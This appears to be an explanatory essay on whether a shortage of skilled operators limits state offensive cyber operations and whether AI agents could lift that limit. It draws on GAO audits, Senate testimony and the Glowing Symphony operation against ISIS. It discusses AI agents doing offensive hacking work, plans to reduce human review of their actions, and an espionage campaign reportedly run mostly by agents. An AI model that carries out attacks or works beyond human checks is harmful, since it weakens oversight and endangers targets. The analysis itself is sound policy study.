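# Does a shortage of skilled hackers limit state cyber operations, and could AI agents lift the limit?

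## The claim that skilled labor limits state hacking

State cyber operations are hacking that governments carry out or sponsor against the computers of other states, companies and people. Most of it is espionage, in which an intelligence service gets into a network, copies what it wants and tries to leave unnoticed. A smaller part consists of destructive attacks, which are meant to disrupt, damage or erase systems. Stuxnet, malware that broke centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, is still the standard example. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel.

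Many more states have prepared to launch cyberattacks than are known to have made destructive ones. The political scientist Max Smeets counted more than 40 states that had publicly set up some kind of military cyber command (*Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, 2022). He has also quoted Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA, the US agency for electronic spying), who told an audience that "well over 100" countries could launch cyberattacks. Yet only seven have made destructive attacks, according to American University's *Book Review* of Smeets's book *No Shortcuts*: the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, North Korea, Iran and Israel. In data on cyber actions from 2000 to 2016, the Cato Institute found few that sought a decisive effect.

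One explanation for the gap is a shortage of skilled hackers. If this is correct, AI agents that do hackers' work could multiply the number of operations. An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out many steps with software tools, without an instruction for each step, and its owner can run many copies at the same time (parallelism). Agents may change much less if governments hold back for other reasons.

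### People, tools, approvals or restraint

A state hacking program may have too few skilled people, especially operators, who work inside a target's network during an operation, issuing commands and reacting to what they find. It may have enough people but lack tools, such as exploits (code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control) that work on the systems it targets. It may also have both but have to wait months for permission. Any of these sets a capacity ceiling, which is the most operations a program can run with its people, tools and procedures, whatever its leaders want. This differs from restraint, where leaders have a working capability and decide not to use it.

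Murphy and Stone (2025) make the labor argument most directly in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. They argue that before AI, nearly every stage of an attack needed human judgment, from picking the target to navigating an unfamiliar network. There were far fewer trained attackers than vulnerable companies, partly because software firms pay well for the same skills. This shortage limited the number of attacks, and many badly defended companies survived because nobody got around to attacking them.

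Murphy and Stone's evidence is indirect. They cite research on Conti, a ransomware gang whose internal records listed open jobs with demanding requirements, and infer that with more staff it would have carried out more attacks. They also cite findings that vulnerability researchers become less effective after about three years and that turning a flaw into a working exploit takes about three weeks. The vacancies are decent evidence of a shortage. But another of their sources found that attackers choose targets likely to be profitable, which fits a shortage of profitable victims about as well as a shortage of hackers. Murphy and Stone also acknowledge that fear of arrest deterred some attacks.

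One objection is that attackers may have held back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone, who write mostly about attacks on companies, reply that such restraint becomes harder to coordinate as attacks get cheaper and attackers multiply. They add that attackers misjudge damage anyway. The alleged culprits in the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, denied intending to cause widespread shortages. States can misjudge damage too, but the coordination problem applies less to a government with one chain of command, which can order its own hackers to stop.

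James Andrew Lewis (2024), in *Is There a Cyber Arms Race?*, rejects the premise of a shortage, at least for military forces. He argues that at least a dozen countries have competent cyber forces but may lack doctrine (settled ideas about how to use a weapon to some purpose) and the political will to accept the risks. Similarly, about 30 countries own advanced fighter aircraft and fewer than ten have used them in combat, but this doesn't mean the others are unable to fly them.

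The comparison is fair but limited, because air forces fly every week in peacetime and some cyber commands can't operate then. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets said that some commands, such as those in Germany and the Netherlands, need a parliamentary mandate and cannot operate in peacetime, even to spy. Such a command struggles to recruit, train and keep good people. Legal restraint can therefore cause a shortage of skill some years later, in which case both explanations can hold.

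### The stages of an operation and the labor in each

Defenders often describe an intrusion with the Cyber Kill Chain, a seven-stage model from the arms maker Lockheed Martin that runs from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives". The model leaves out most of what happens inside the attacker's own government, so describing a state program requires a somewhat broader list of activities.

An operation begins with target development, the intelligence work of choosing a target and learning how its systems work. Specialists the military calls targeteers nominate targets and estimate collateral damage, while analysts map networks. If the target is physical machinery, the team also needs engineers. Smeets told the podcast Hear This Idea that before Stuxnet, the attackers rebuilt the Natanz installation with centrifuges from Gaddafi's Libya and tested their code on the copy.

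Next, vulnerability analysts look for software flaws. The most prized are zero-days, which the software's maker does not know about and has not fixed. Developers turn flaws into exploits and write implants, hidden software that stays on a machine so that the attackers can control it later. Testers then try to make sure that the exploits and implants work on computers their developers have never seen. Smeets quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks that knowing what conditions a tool will encounter, and handling them, is harder than finding the flaw.

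An operation also needs infrastructure. Attackers work through servers, domain names and accounts that somebody has to rent, register, maintain and discard. Fancy Bear, a Russian hacking group, spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure for its operations around the 2016 US presidential election. Other infrastructure lasts for years, such as databases of possible targets and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for training or testing attackers and defenders.

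Breaking into a network may take little more than a convincing email, though somebody has to write it in the right language. Occasionally it takes a person on site, as with Stuxnet, where a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic collected intelligence that helped the attackers update and install the malware.

In hands-on-keyboard work, an operator moves through the network live after gaining entry. The US military calls its trained offensive operators interactive on-net operators, or IONs. Their first foothold seldom gives them full control, so they have to widen their access, avoid detection and decide how to handle surprises. The intended effect, such as copying files, wiping disks or stopping a machine, may take less time than this work. A military operation may still need people to time that effect to the hour with other forces.

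Approval and assessment complete the list. Lawyers review the plan, and commanders or ministers sign it, usually before the live work starts and sometimes again before the effect is triggered. Afterwards, analysts judge whether the operation achieved anything. Smeets gives the example of a US operation that flawlessly wipes an Iranian oil company's server but does not change Iranian foreign policy.

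It is hard to know from outside how the work divides among these stages, but *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, attempts to estimate it. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how many human-days a median colleague, without AI, would need at each stage of the Cyberattack Chain to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet and NotPetya. On average, weaponization, roughly the making of exploits and malware, took 36 percent of the resources, reconnaissance 19 percent, and installing the malware 3 percent. Actions on objectives took almost 18 percent, an average raised by the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign.

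So more than half of the estimated effort came before any contact with the target's network. The estimates are guesses by one or two of Google's experts per attack about the effort needed to repeat it. The real share of planning and approval must be larger, because the experts had read a detailed description of each attack and had no general or minister to persuade.

### PETIO, and why people come first

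Smeets divides the components of a cyber force into people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organizational structure (PETIO). Other breakdowns are similar. *Offensive Cyber Capabilities and State Violence* (Egloff and Shires, 2021) defines a capability as a combination of people, technologies and organizational attributes, and the Atlantic Council (2021) lists exploit development, malware, command and control, operational management, and training and support.

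Smeets is distinctive in ranking people first. He does so because hacking depends more on problem-solving than on equipment, and because the other ingredients are useless without someone to make and use them. He also counts many more people than hackers. Operators and developers need assistants to register accounts and buy tools from private companies, system administrators to keep everything running, strategists to say what an operation is for, and lawyers to train, advise and monitor them. Linguists and country specialists predict how people in the target organization will react. Other staff run human resources, deal with allied agencies and talk to the press.

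Smeets ranks exploits low, perhaps last. He cites Rob Joyce, who ran the NSA's hacking unit and said that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. Publicly known flaws are enough when owners are slow to fix them, and makers of industrial control systems took 150 days on average just to issue a fix. The interviewer for Hear This Idea raised a good counterexample. WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging attacks on record, both relied on exploits leaked from US intelligence. Smeets agreed that without the leak the damage would probably have spread less widely. A rare exploit can evidently replace a good deal of skill when the attacker does not much care whom it hits.

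Smeets's own distinction between targeted and untargeted operations explains this. He compares hacking to stealing a handbag from a car. Smashing the window of a parked car on a dark street is easy, but taking the bag from one particular car at two in the afternoon, while it is moving, requires a whole organization. He says a single hacking course is enough for an untargeted operation, whereas one that must have a specific effect at a specific time is often very hard. States under few legal constraints can attack whatever their tools happen to work on, while states that worry about law and collateral damage have to tailor their tools to the target, which takes far more labor per attack.

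Even if people matter most to a state's cyber program, they may not be its scarcest resource. A program may have excellent operators who spend their days waiting for approval to act. Lewis praises Smeets's emphasis on human talent but thinks the framework also needs a place for strategy.

### Two formulas

An operation has to pass through all its stages, so over a month a program finishes only as many operations as its slowest stage can handle:

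output = the smallest of the stage capacities

Phetmanee (2026), in *Constraint Migration*, assumes that the stages of an operation run in series without interfering with each other. Under that assumption, speeding up any stage other than the slowest does not increase output. If two stages tie for slowest, both must improve before output rises. If some stages need human authority and cannot go faster, the slowest of them limits the whole operation's output, however fast the automated stages become. If AI can speed up those human stages a little, the limit rises only by that much. Phetmanee offers no empirical validation, and real operations run stages in parallel and repeat earlier ones.

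The second formula concerns the work within one operation. Suppose that a share s of it stays human and the rest becomes k times faster. An operation that used to take one unit of time now takes s for the human part and (1 − s)/k for the rest, so

total speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the second term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 1/s. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from a 1967 argument about computers with many processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI, with agents in place of processors.

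Suppose an operation needs 200 hours of skilled work and humans must do 20 of them, so s is 0.1. If agents do the other 180 hours of work ten times as fast, the operation takes 20 + 18 = 38 hours, a speed-up of about 5.3. If they work a hundred times as fast, it takes 21.8 hours, a speed-up of about 9.2. Even with infinitely fast agents, it would still take 20 hours, a speed-up of 10.

For a program with many targets, running more operations may matter more than finishing each one sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* applies Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl, in which extra capacity is used to do more routine jobs in the same time. Ten operators who each work 160 hours a month have 1,600 hours in total, enough for eight operations at 200 hours each. If parallel agents take over everything except the 20 hours per operation that need a human, the same ten people can handle 80. But if the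 government approves only four operations a month, approvals set the limit with or without agents.

| Invented program | Operations the staff can handle per month | Approvals per month | Operations carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 operators, no agents | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 operators, no agents | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 operators with agents | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 operators with agents, faster approval | 80 | 40 | 40 |

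Doubling the number of operators does not increase output, and neither does adding AI agents. The agents increase output only when approvals rise to 40, and approval is still the slowest stage even then.

The estimates from Rodriguez and colleagues give a rough idea of realistic values of s. If AI eliminated the effort of reconnaissance and weaponization but didn't change the other stages, about 45 percent of the total effort would remain, limiting the speed-up to about 2.2 times. A tenfold speed-up would require agents to take over most of the live work as well, as they reportedly did in the espionage campaign GTG-1002.

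Experts disagree widely about how AI affects the number of attacks. Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated AI's effects on one attack scenario for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Their estimates varied far more for quantities, including how many attempts an attacker makes per year, than for the chance that a given step succeeds.

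### Telling a ceiling from restraint

A low count of attacks fits both explanations, so any test has to look at what leaders wanted and what changed.

The most direct evidence of limited capacity is commanders asking for operations that the program cannot supply, since restraint would not explain the shortfall. Ash Carter, the former US defense secretary, complained that his cyber forces offered few options against the Islamic State and that those options were often not very effective. Some generals thought the same operations were highly effective, and Smeets suspects that these judgments depend partly on a person's job. A finished plan that goes unused is evidence of restraint. After Stuxnet, the United States prepared Nitro Zeus, a plan to damage critical infrastructure across Iran if negotiations failed, but never used it. Because the plan was never tested in use, outsiders don't know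 how much of it would have worked.

A state's capacity may also be limited if its cyberattacks decline while it still has a strong motive to attack, as it would during a war. Such a decline suggests that the state ran short of people, tools or prepared targets. Russia's campaign in Ukraine is the obvious case to examine. But an apparent decline could also mean that defenders improved, victims stopped publishing what happened to them, or the attackers found spying more useful.

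Another way to test the claim is to see what happens when a government loosens its rules for approving operations. If operations soon multiply, capable people were waiting for permission. If the number hardly changes, either people or tools were in short supply or leaders had little interest in such operations to begin with. According to Smeets, a US operation like Stuxnet needed the president's approval until 2018, so it is natural to compare the years before and after that change, though secrecy makes operations hard to count. An increase alone would not show whether slow approval or restraint had held operations back. That depends on what happened to the requests. Plans that waited but were eventually approved suggest slow procedure, while many refusals, or no requests at all, suggest restraint.

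Timing also complicates the test. A command that has been forbidden to operate for years will have few practiced people when the ban ends. Smeets told Hear This Idea that some countries once thought six weeks of training was enough for an operator, and that others have since concluded it takes at least a year. A flat count in the first months after the rules change could therefore be an effect of the old restrictions.

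## United States: training and keeping military hackers

US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations, gets its operators from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. These services recruit and pay the operators and assign them to the command's Cyber Mission Force, whose teams attack foreign networks and defend American ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how well this works, so there is decent public evidence on how long the military takes to train operators and how easily it loses them.

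### What an operator costs

A future ION completes basic training and a course for a broader career field, then several advanced courses and a certification. According to GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022), the advanced courses and certification take from one year to nearly three and cost between $220,000 and $500,000 a person. Army, Air Force and Marine Corps officials supplied the costs. GAO could not produce its own estimate because the price changes with the training contract and the number of students. Part of the training time is spent waiting. Army officials described long breaks between courses and delays before nominees could start.

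The services could not always keep operators who completed ION training. The Navy and the Air Force required three more years of active duty, enough for roughly one assignment. The Army had no rule specific to ION training. GAO estimated that under its general rules an officer would owe about 1.88 years and an enlisted soldier about 2.4, but career counselors lacked the information to apply them, and some officers left the military soon after finishing a year-long course. The Marine Corps had no rule at all. A marine who began training as early as possible had about 13 months left to serve afterwards, so the Corps could easily spend longer training an operator than employing one.

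The services have since changed their rules to close those gaps. The Marine Corps set a service obligation in January 2023, the Army set one for officers that August, and GAO now lists all six of its recommendations as implemented. But the Marine Corps obligation would have kept almost nobody in uniform before the spring of 2026, when a marine who started a two-year course in early 2023 might have been free to leave under the old rules.

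GAO also found that the usual staffing figures did not show the worst shortages. In 2021 the Army had filled 98 percent of the posts in its career field for enlisted cyber operations specialists. Soldiers from that field do eight jobs at Cyber Command, and the command's officials told GAO that three of those jobs, all of high value to them, were critically short of people. Only the Navy tracked its people by job at the time, but the other three services now do too.

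*Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, according to a Pentagon official, the department was 24,000 people short in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) used a narrower definition and counted about 61,000 military and civilian personnel, plus more than 9,500 contractors, in almost 440 organizations, including Air Force communications squadrons and offices that protect the networks of other defense agencies. IONs must be a small fraction of either total, so a 10 percent vacancy rate across the whole workforce is very weak evidence of whether the military has enough of them.

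According to the Russian magazine Profile, Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that Cyber Command had been chronically short of specialists in key posts since its founding in 2010, and that foreign conflicts had increased its workload over the past year. This fits what GAO heard from the command, but the account is secondhand and gives no figures.

### Why more money helps only after a delay

The number of operators a service can sustain depends on how many graduate each year and how long they stay:

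operators = graduates per year × average years served after graduation

A hypothetical service admits 40 students a year to a two-year course, and 10 of them fail. If the 30 graduates each serve exactly three years, the service always has 30 × 3 = 90 operators. If they stayed only 1.88 years, GAO's estimate for Army officers, it would have about 56. With the Marine Corps figure of 13 months, it would have 32 or 33. Training would cost the same in every case.

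If Congress paid for twice as many students, the service would gain no extra operators for almost two years, because the additional students would still be in class. The number of operators would then rise by 30 a year until it reached 180. The service could instead spend the money on bonuses that persuade every operator to stay for a fourth year. This would add only 30 operators in total, but they would be available within a year and would already know the job. The table counts operators just after each year's class has graduated and the longest-serving class has left.

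| Years after the money arrives | Operators if intake doubles | Operators if everyone stays a fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 90 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 150 | 120 |
| 4 | 180 | 120 |

Both forces have 120 operators in year two, but half of those in the first column have just finished training, compared with a quarter in the second.

The example favors the first plan, since it assumes that the service can find twice as many suitable recruits without a larger share of them failing. War on the Rocks' *The Pentagon Still Cannot Manage Cyber Talent at Scale. Here’s the Fix*, a commentary by a former Navy psychologist who discloses a commercial interest in the subject, argues that the Pentagon's main problem is managing talent rather than recruiting it. The military's general entrance exam is too broad to show who will be good at a particular cyber job, and when candidates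 fail late in the course, their places and the money spent on training them are lost.

Paying soldiers to stay appears to be much cheaper than replacing them. Army Cyber Command officials told GAO that replacing a soldier certified as an ION costs about $400,000, while the retention bonus was $92,000 spread over six years. If the replacement serves three years, the Army pays about $133,000 for each year of work, before salary. The bonus costs about $15,000 a year. Some recipients would have stayed anyway, but on these figures the bonus is still cheaper as long as it persuades about one recipient in nine to stay.

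But $15,000 a year is small compared with what the same person can earn elsewhere. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told Pentagon officials in January 2026 that the people they wanted were already making $400,000 or $600,000. The services spent at least $160 million a year on cyber retention bonuses from 2017 to 2021, but their officials told GAO that they still had trouble keeping qualified people.

### CYBERCOM 2.0

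CYBERCOM 2.0 is the Pentagon's plan to change how the services recruit, train and keep cyber personnel. The defense secretary approved it in the fall of 2025, and Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary for cyber policy, oversees it. In *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (2026), she conceded that the old approach had made it hard to recruit people with the right aptitude, train them quickly and keep the most experienced operators when private companies offered more.

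Sutton and two generals explained the details of the plan at the January hearing, transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department's Cyber Force Generation Plan* (2026). The plan has 97 tasks. Recruits will take a test of aptitude for cyber work, and all the services will pay the same incentives. Operators will be able to stay in operational jobs instead of moving on after a single tour, and some will specialize in fields such as industrial control systems. Units will rotate, which is meant to prevent burnout. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then the acting commander, said the problems the plan has to fix include duplicate training, uncompetitive pay, administrative chores and a relentless pace of operations.

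Most of these measures aim to increase the years served, the second term of the formula. Rudd (2026), who now heads Cyber Command, makes the same point in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, and expects the plan to produce enough mastery to "overmatch quantity with quality". Keeping people longer is probably the right first step, because a larger intake takes a long time to produce skilled operators, but the plan gives little reason to expect many more operators soon.

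Gillibrand was skeptical, pointing out that Cyber Command has had authority over the training of its forces since 2017 and asking why it hadn't done these things before. Hartman reasonably replied that the command did not control the money until 2024, so it could not make the services comply. Gillibrand also noted that the plan's new training center will not be fully operational until the third quarter of fiscal 2031. Sutton said that the center would buy courses from industry and universities rather than put up buildings, and that the date refers to a complete curriculum for the entire force, with pilot programs starting earlier.

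Gillibrand would prefer a service academy for cyber, which would offer free college in return for years of service, because the military can compete on tuition even if it can't compete on salary. The government paid for Sutton's master's degree on similar terms, and she was still there more than 20 years later. Hartman also saw merit in an academy, but he opposed taking cyber forces away from the existing services, as supporters of a separate cyber force want to do. He said he needs the Air Force's expertise if he has to plan an operation against an enemy's air defenses.

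The case for a separate force is that cyber is, in Gillibrand's words, "not a top priority" for any of the services that now supply the people. A new service would presumably make cyber a top priority and might retain operators for longer. But it would recruit from the same labor market and its students would need the same courses, so it would still face the delay shown in the table. Sutton treats whether to create a separate force as a different debate and says that CYBERCOM 2.0 would suit either structure.

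### Does demand exceed supply?

The US military has had authority to treat cyber operations as a traditional military activity since 2018, and American officials say that commanders now ask for more operations than the force can carry out. "The demand far exceeds the supply we have," Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber chief, said at a conference in September 2026 (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*).

Brigadier General Ryan Messer of the Joint Staff had told the Senate Armed Services Committee much the same in January. He said that demand was at an all-time high and that the size of the Cyber Mission Force forced the military to prioritize some efforts and accept risk in others, which could delay its response to new threats. Rudd reported that the force met its readiness standards but was too small for the threats it faced. He added that when the Pentagon authorized the force in 2012, it had not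 fully foreseen what sustained, large-scale operations would require. If they are right, the existing teams are trained and staffed well enough to do their work, but the military has too few teams.

All three have an incentive to say this. Sutton described building more capabilities as her single priority, and Messer and Rudd were addressing senators who help decide what the military may spend. None of them said how many requests the force had turned down. Commanders also pay nothing from their own budgets for Cyber Command's help, which may lead them to ask for more of it.

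The bonuses are stronger evidence of a shortage, because military services that pay more than $160 million a year to keep cyber personnel presumably believe they would otherwise lose people they need. GAO is more neutral than Cyber Command, but its finding that three jobs are understaffed also relies on what the command's officials told it. On balance, the shortage of skilled people looks real.

It is much less clear that the shortage has reduced the number of destructive attacks. Much of the demand is for defense. Messer cited the military's Indo-Pacific command, which regards defensive cyber operations as its first line of defense. Rudd's teams went abroad more than two dozen times in 2025 to look for intruders on partner countries' networks. A government can have too few people for this work and still decline, for political reasons, to attack power grids. "Supply" also need not mean people.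 Sutton spoke of capabilities, so the shortage could as well be of exploits or of access to the right networks.

### What the command is doing with AI

AI agents appeal to a command in this position because they might add capacity without the long wait for graduates. Sutton told the House that AI would automate lower-risk work that cyber personnel do now, so they could concentrate on their most specialized skills. Suppose such work takes up 30 percent of an operator's time and agents could do all of it. Each operator could then handle 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as many operations. For the invented service with 90 operators, the gain would equal almost 39 more operators, without the two years it takes to train each one.

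The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, has the same hope for its whole cyber workforce. She thinks the department must use its skilled people much more effectively (Graham, 2026, *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says*).

Cyber Command has started to seek more money for AI. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the command asked for $5 million for an effort called "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027. The new request is less than the services were spending each year on retention bonuses, and it equals about 3.5 percent of the nearly $4 billion that Rudd says his command controls. At the Army's cost per operator, it would also cover the replacement of about 345 IONs, if the Army could find and train them. Some of the money is for defense.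 The budget documents mention processing large volumes of data, identifying malicious activity and responding to threats faster than humans can, which is mostly defensive language.

Accounts differ somewhat on how far the work has progressed. Hartman told the Senate in January that the command was no longer running AI pilots to learn from them and was using AI for real missions, including planning and targeting. Rudd's later statement describes a growing series of pilot projects, many with operational effects. An unnamed command official told Matishak that everyone was doing their own "home brew" thing, and other sources wanted the new chief AI officer, Ronzelle Green, to bring the scattered efforts together. Each account is probably true of some part of the organization.

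The most concrete public example is Task Force Lexington, which Army Cyber Command started in April 2026. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, described it at a conference in October (MeriTalk, 2026). The task force matches AI agents to people's jobs on cyber teams. It began with a few roles, such as data engineers and exploitation analysts (who help work out how to get into a target's network and what to do there). It has since mapped out agents for every role on a Cyber Protection Team, a defensive unit. Eubank said the command was using agents to run and defend the network and to carry out attacks.

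Cyber Command had told GAO that exploitation analyst was one of its three critical jobs, along with ION and capability developer, so an agent that does an analyst's work well would relieve a real shortage. MeriTalk's account does not mention agents in the ION's role and gives no figures for time saved or operations completed.

### What human checking does to the gain

For now, humans check everything the Army's agents do. Eubank said each team of agents reports daily to its human team, which reviews the work and retrains the agents where necessary. This checking is part of the work humans still do, which limits how much agents can speed up an operation overall.

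Suppose an analyst works 160 hours a month and needs ten hours for each task, so she finishes 16 tasks. If an agent does each task in minutes and she needs two hours to check the result, she can finish 80, five times as many. If one result in ten is so bad that she has to redo the task herself, the average task takes her three hours and she finishes 53. If three in ten are that bad, the average rises to five hours and she finishes 32, twice as many as without the agent. These numbers are invented and exclude the time she spends retraining the agent.

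Running more agents doesn't help the person who checks their results, because the extra results wait in a queue. The program gains more from agents that make fewer mistakes or produce results that are quicker to check.

How long it takes to check an agent's work depends on the task. A developer can often test in minutes whether software runs, but judging whether an agent has correctly understood an unfamiliar network may take nearly as long as studying the network oneself. The checker must also be capable of doing that analysis, and so is likely to come from the same small group of people whose shortage the agents were supposed to relieve. An analyst can check a report at the end of the day, but a wrong command inside an enemy's network may expose the operation immediately, so the agent has to wait for someone to check the command before it acts.

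Eubank intends to have people check less of the agents' work over time. For each task, the task force asks whether the agent can do it alone or a human should still review it, and it gives the agents more freedom as they prove reliable. The Army is preparing to go further on its own networks. Its Project Griffin is meant to produce a system that detects intruders and acts against them within limits that a human operator has set beforehand, according to Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser. Because people would set the limits rather than approve each action, the number of actions could grow without more people to check them. This is easier to accept on the Army's own networks, where it can usually repair a mistake, than on another country's, where a mistake could expose the operation or cause unintended damage.

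## Operation Glowing Symphony: the time taken by approval

In Operation Glowing Symphony, in November 2016, Cyber Command took over many of the accounts and servers that the Islamic State used to distribute propaganda, locked out their owners and deleted the contents. It is one of the few cases where outsiders can see how long a government took to approve a cyber operation, because the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, has published declassified orders and assessments. The government redacted much of the detail, including most of the dates on which agencies raised objections.

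### The team and the preparation

WNYC's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019), a radio investigation based on interviews with participants, reports that Cyber Command had attacked ISIS servers before, but replacements appeared almost as soon as one went down. The idea for a larger operation came mostly from a Marine reservist identified only as Neil. He spent months tracing the group's videos and magazines back to their source and noticed that it managed worldwide distribution through just ten core accounts and servers.

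In May 2016 the military created Joint Task Force Ares to fight the Islamic State online. Steve Donald, a Naval Reserve captain, had to find people for it. Most came from an Army cyber headquarters in Georgia, and he added forensics specialists, malware experts and analysts who had studied the Islamic State for years. The command thus staffed its most complex operation to date with people it already had, though their other work presumably suffered.

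The hacking was fairly ordinary. Operators got in partly through a phishing email, then spread through the network and collected passwords. A former defense official said in a Washington Post report, cited by The Washington Times (2017), that the job "didn't require exquisite tools". Knowledge of the targets was harder to get. On the first night, a security question asking for a pet's name stopped one team, and Neil thought they would lose the next 20 or 30 targets as a result. An analyst who had watched the account's owner for a year knew that the owner answered every such question with 1257.

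### Eight weeks for permission, or more

*Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) arranges the released documents by date, which makes it possible to roughly divide the time.

| Date | Step | Days since the first briefing |
|---|---|---|
| April 12, 2016 | Cyber Command sets out a general mission against the group | 0 |
| May 5, 2016 | An order creates the task force | 23 |
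| September 12, 2016 | Planners finish a written concept of the operation | 153 |
| November 8, 2016 | The military authorizes the operation | 210 |

If the agencies did most of their formal review between the written concept and the authorization, approval took about eight weeks (57 days) out of seven months (210 days). By Amdahl's law, doing the technical work ten times as fast would have cut the total to about 72 days. Even instant technical work would have left the 57 days of approval, making the whole process about 3.7 times as fast.

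Technical work and approval overlapped. Many of the ten core accounts and servers were outside Syria and Iraq, on machines that also held civilian data. The task force spent months on small missions to show officials and members of Congress that it could remove Islamic State files from a server without touching other data stored there, such as hospital records. This was skilled technical work, but much of its purpose was to get permission. Planners were also still developing targets and assigning forces while the agencies reviewed the plan. The 57 days may therefore overstate or understate the time taken by approval, though the months of test missions make an underestimate more likely.

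The attack took far less time than either. Neil said he knew within about 15 minutes that it was on pace. After the teams seized the ten core accounts and servers, they worked through the rest of the target list in five or six hours.

### What the agencies had to agree on

U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* describes the review. Planners sent the concept to partner agencies, briefed the State Department and the Pentagon's policy office by video, and held a conference that settled some of the objections. A targeting board confirmed that the Islamic State was a valid military target. The planners then submitted the package to the Justice Department.

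Every offensive mission needed a "strike package" of four documents: the concept of the operation, a legal review, an assessment of the intelligence the government might gain or lose by acting, and an assessment of the political and military consequences. Planners also had to make sure they would not disrupt another agency's work in the same network, a check officials call deconfliction. Cyber Command complained that the meetings and briefings took up a lot of its staff's time. Other agencies struggled to produce their political-military assessments by the deadline.

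Cyber Command could not resolve some agencies' objections, so it took the dispute to the defense secretary, a procedure it had hardly ever used. Senior officials from across the government met in a series of committees and changed the plan, and the secretary approved the revised version. Cyber Command wrote that the time spent negotiating had prevented it from doing something as originally designed, but censors removed the words that identified it.

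Checking the targets was also slow. *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains in its mission* (Vavra, 2020) quotes a briefing that described the process as "lengthy and difficult". Cyber Command recommended that all parties follow the established standards and comment at the same time, so poor procedure, rather than real disagreement, probably caused some of the delay.

But some of the disagreement was real. Ash Carter, then defense secretary, later wrote that when Cyber Command produced something useful, intelligence agencies tended to delay it or try to prevent its use because they feared losing a source of information. He also found the command's own options weak, so he blamed both its abilities and the approval process.

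American officials also faced political problems because some of the group's material sat on servers in allied countries. The plan for notifying other governments listed Israeli and Dutch contacts, but their role is still unknown. According to HSToday, the military's cyber teams also proposed passing some targets to allies to attack. That might have saved American labor, but it would have meant sharing information that the military usually keeps to itself.

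*The American way of cyber warfare and the case of ISIS* (Work, 2019) describes these reviews as showing remarkable restraint and suggests they could be a model for other countries. This is a fair reading, since the agencies were deciding whether the operation was worth its risks. Their restraint changed and delayed the plan, but they eventually let it proceed. Without the text of the objections, outsiders cannot tell how much of the eight weeks was spent weighing risks and how much waiting for paperwork.

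### The effect on the Islamic State

After 30 days, Cyber Command judged that the operation had taken up the Islamic State's time and resources, but that some effects were temporary and it was too early to tell whether they would last. *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* is more confident and credits the operation with disrupting the group's media. Three people familiar with the military's internal reviews told WNYC that six months after the launch, most of the media servers were still down and the group had not managed to rebuild them. The group had plenty of cash but few credit cards or bank accounts, which made it hard to buy new servers.

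There is also some independent evidence. Audrey Alexander, a researcher at George Washington University, found that English-language extremist activity on Twitter had fluctuated around a downward trend, then dropped sharply in November 2016. It had not recovered by April 2017, when her data ended. The timing fits, but the decline had begun before the operation, and ground forces were driving the group out of its territory. Cyber Command had coordinated the operation with the offensive in Mosul, so the two effects are hard to separate.

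The earlier attacks had failed because the group recovered quickly, and preventing another recovery took constant work. The first approval covered 30 days, but the operation was still running in July 2017, and the task force was still in the group's networks three years after the launch. A campaign that long makes the supply of operators more important relative to the first eight weeks of review.

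The command was also short of skilled people and equipment in places. It had not prepared for the terabytes of data it took from the servers and had to find ways to store and study it. The group that developed its tools had a limited staff, according to C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation* (2020).

### The rules before and after 2018

Glowing Symphony took place under Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), an Obama administration order that required presidential approval for offensive and defensive cyber operations outside American networks. The Cipher Brief notes, however, that the president could designate someone else to give that approval.

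In August 2018 the Trump administration replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is still classified. NSPM-13 gave the defense secretary more authority over certain military cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Washington Post, quoted in PJ Media's *White House Authorizes “Offensive Operations” As Part of New Cyber Security Strategy* (2018), reported that the military could now act without a lengthy approval process as long as the action did not amount to a use of force, kill anyone, destroy anything or do major economic damage. A seriously destructive attack would presumably still need higher-level approval.

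Chesney (2019), in *CYBERCOM's Out-of-Network Operations*, had expected the memorandum to reduce the agencies' part in vetting operations, but a Cyber Command general said that it still required very close coordination with them. Chesney noted that the agencies might still have lost some of their power to block a plan.

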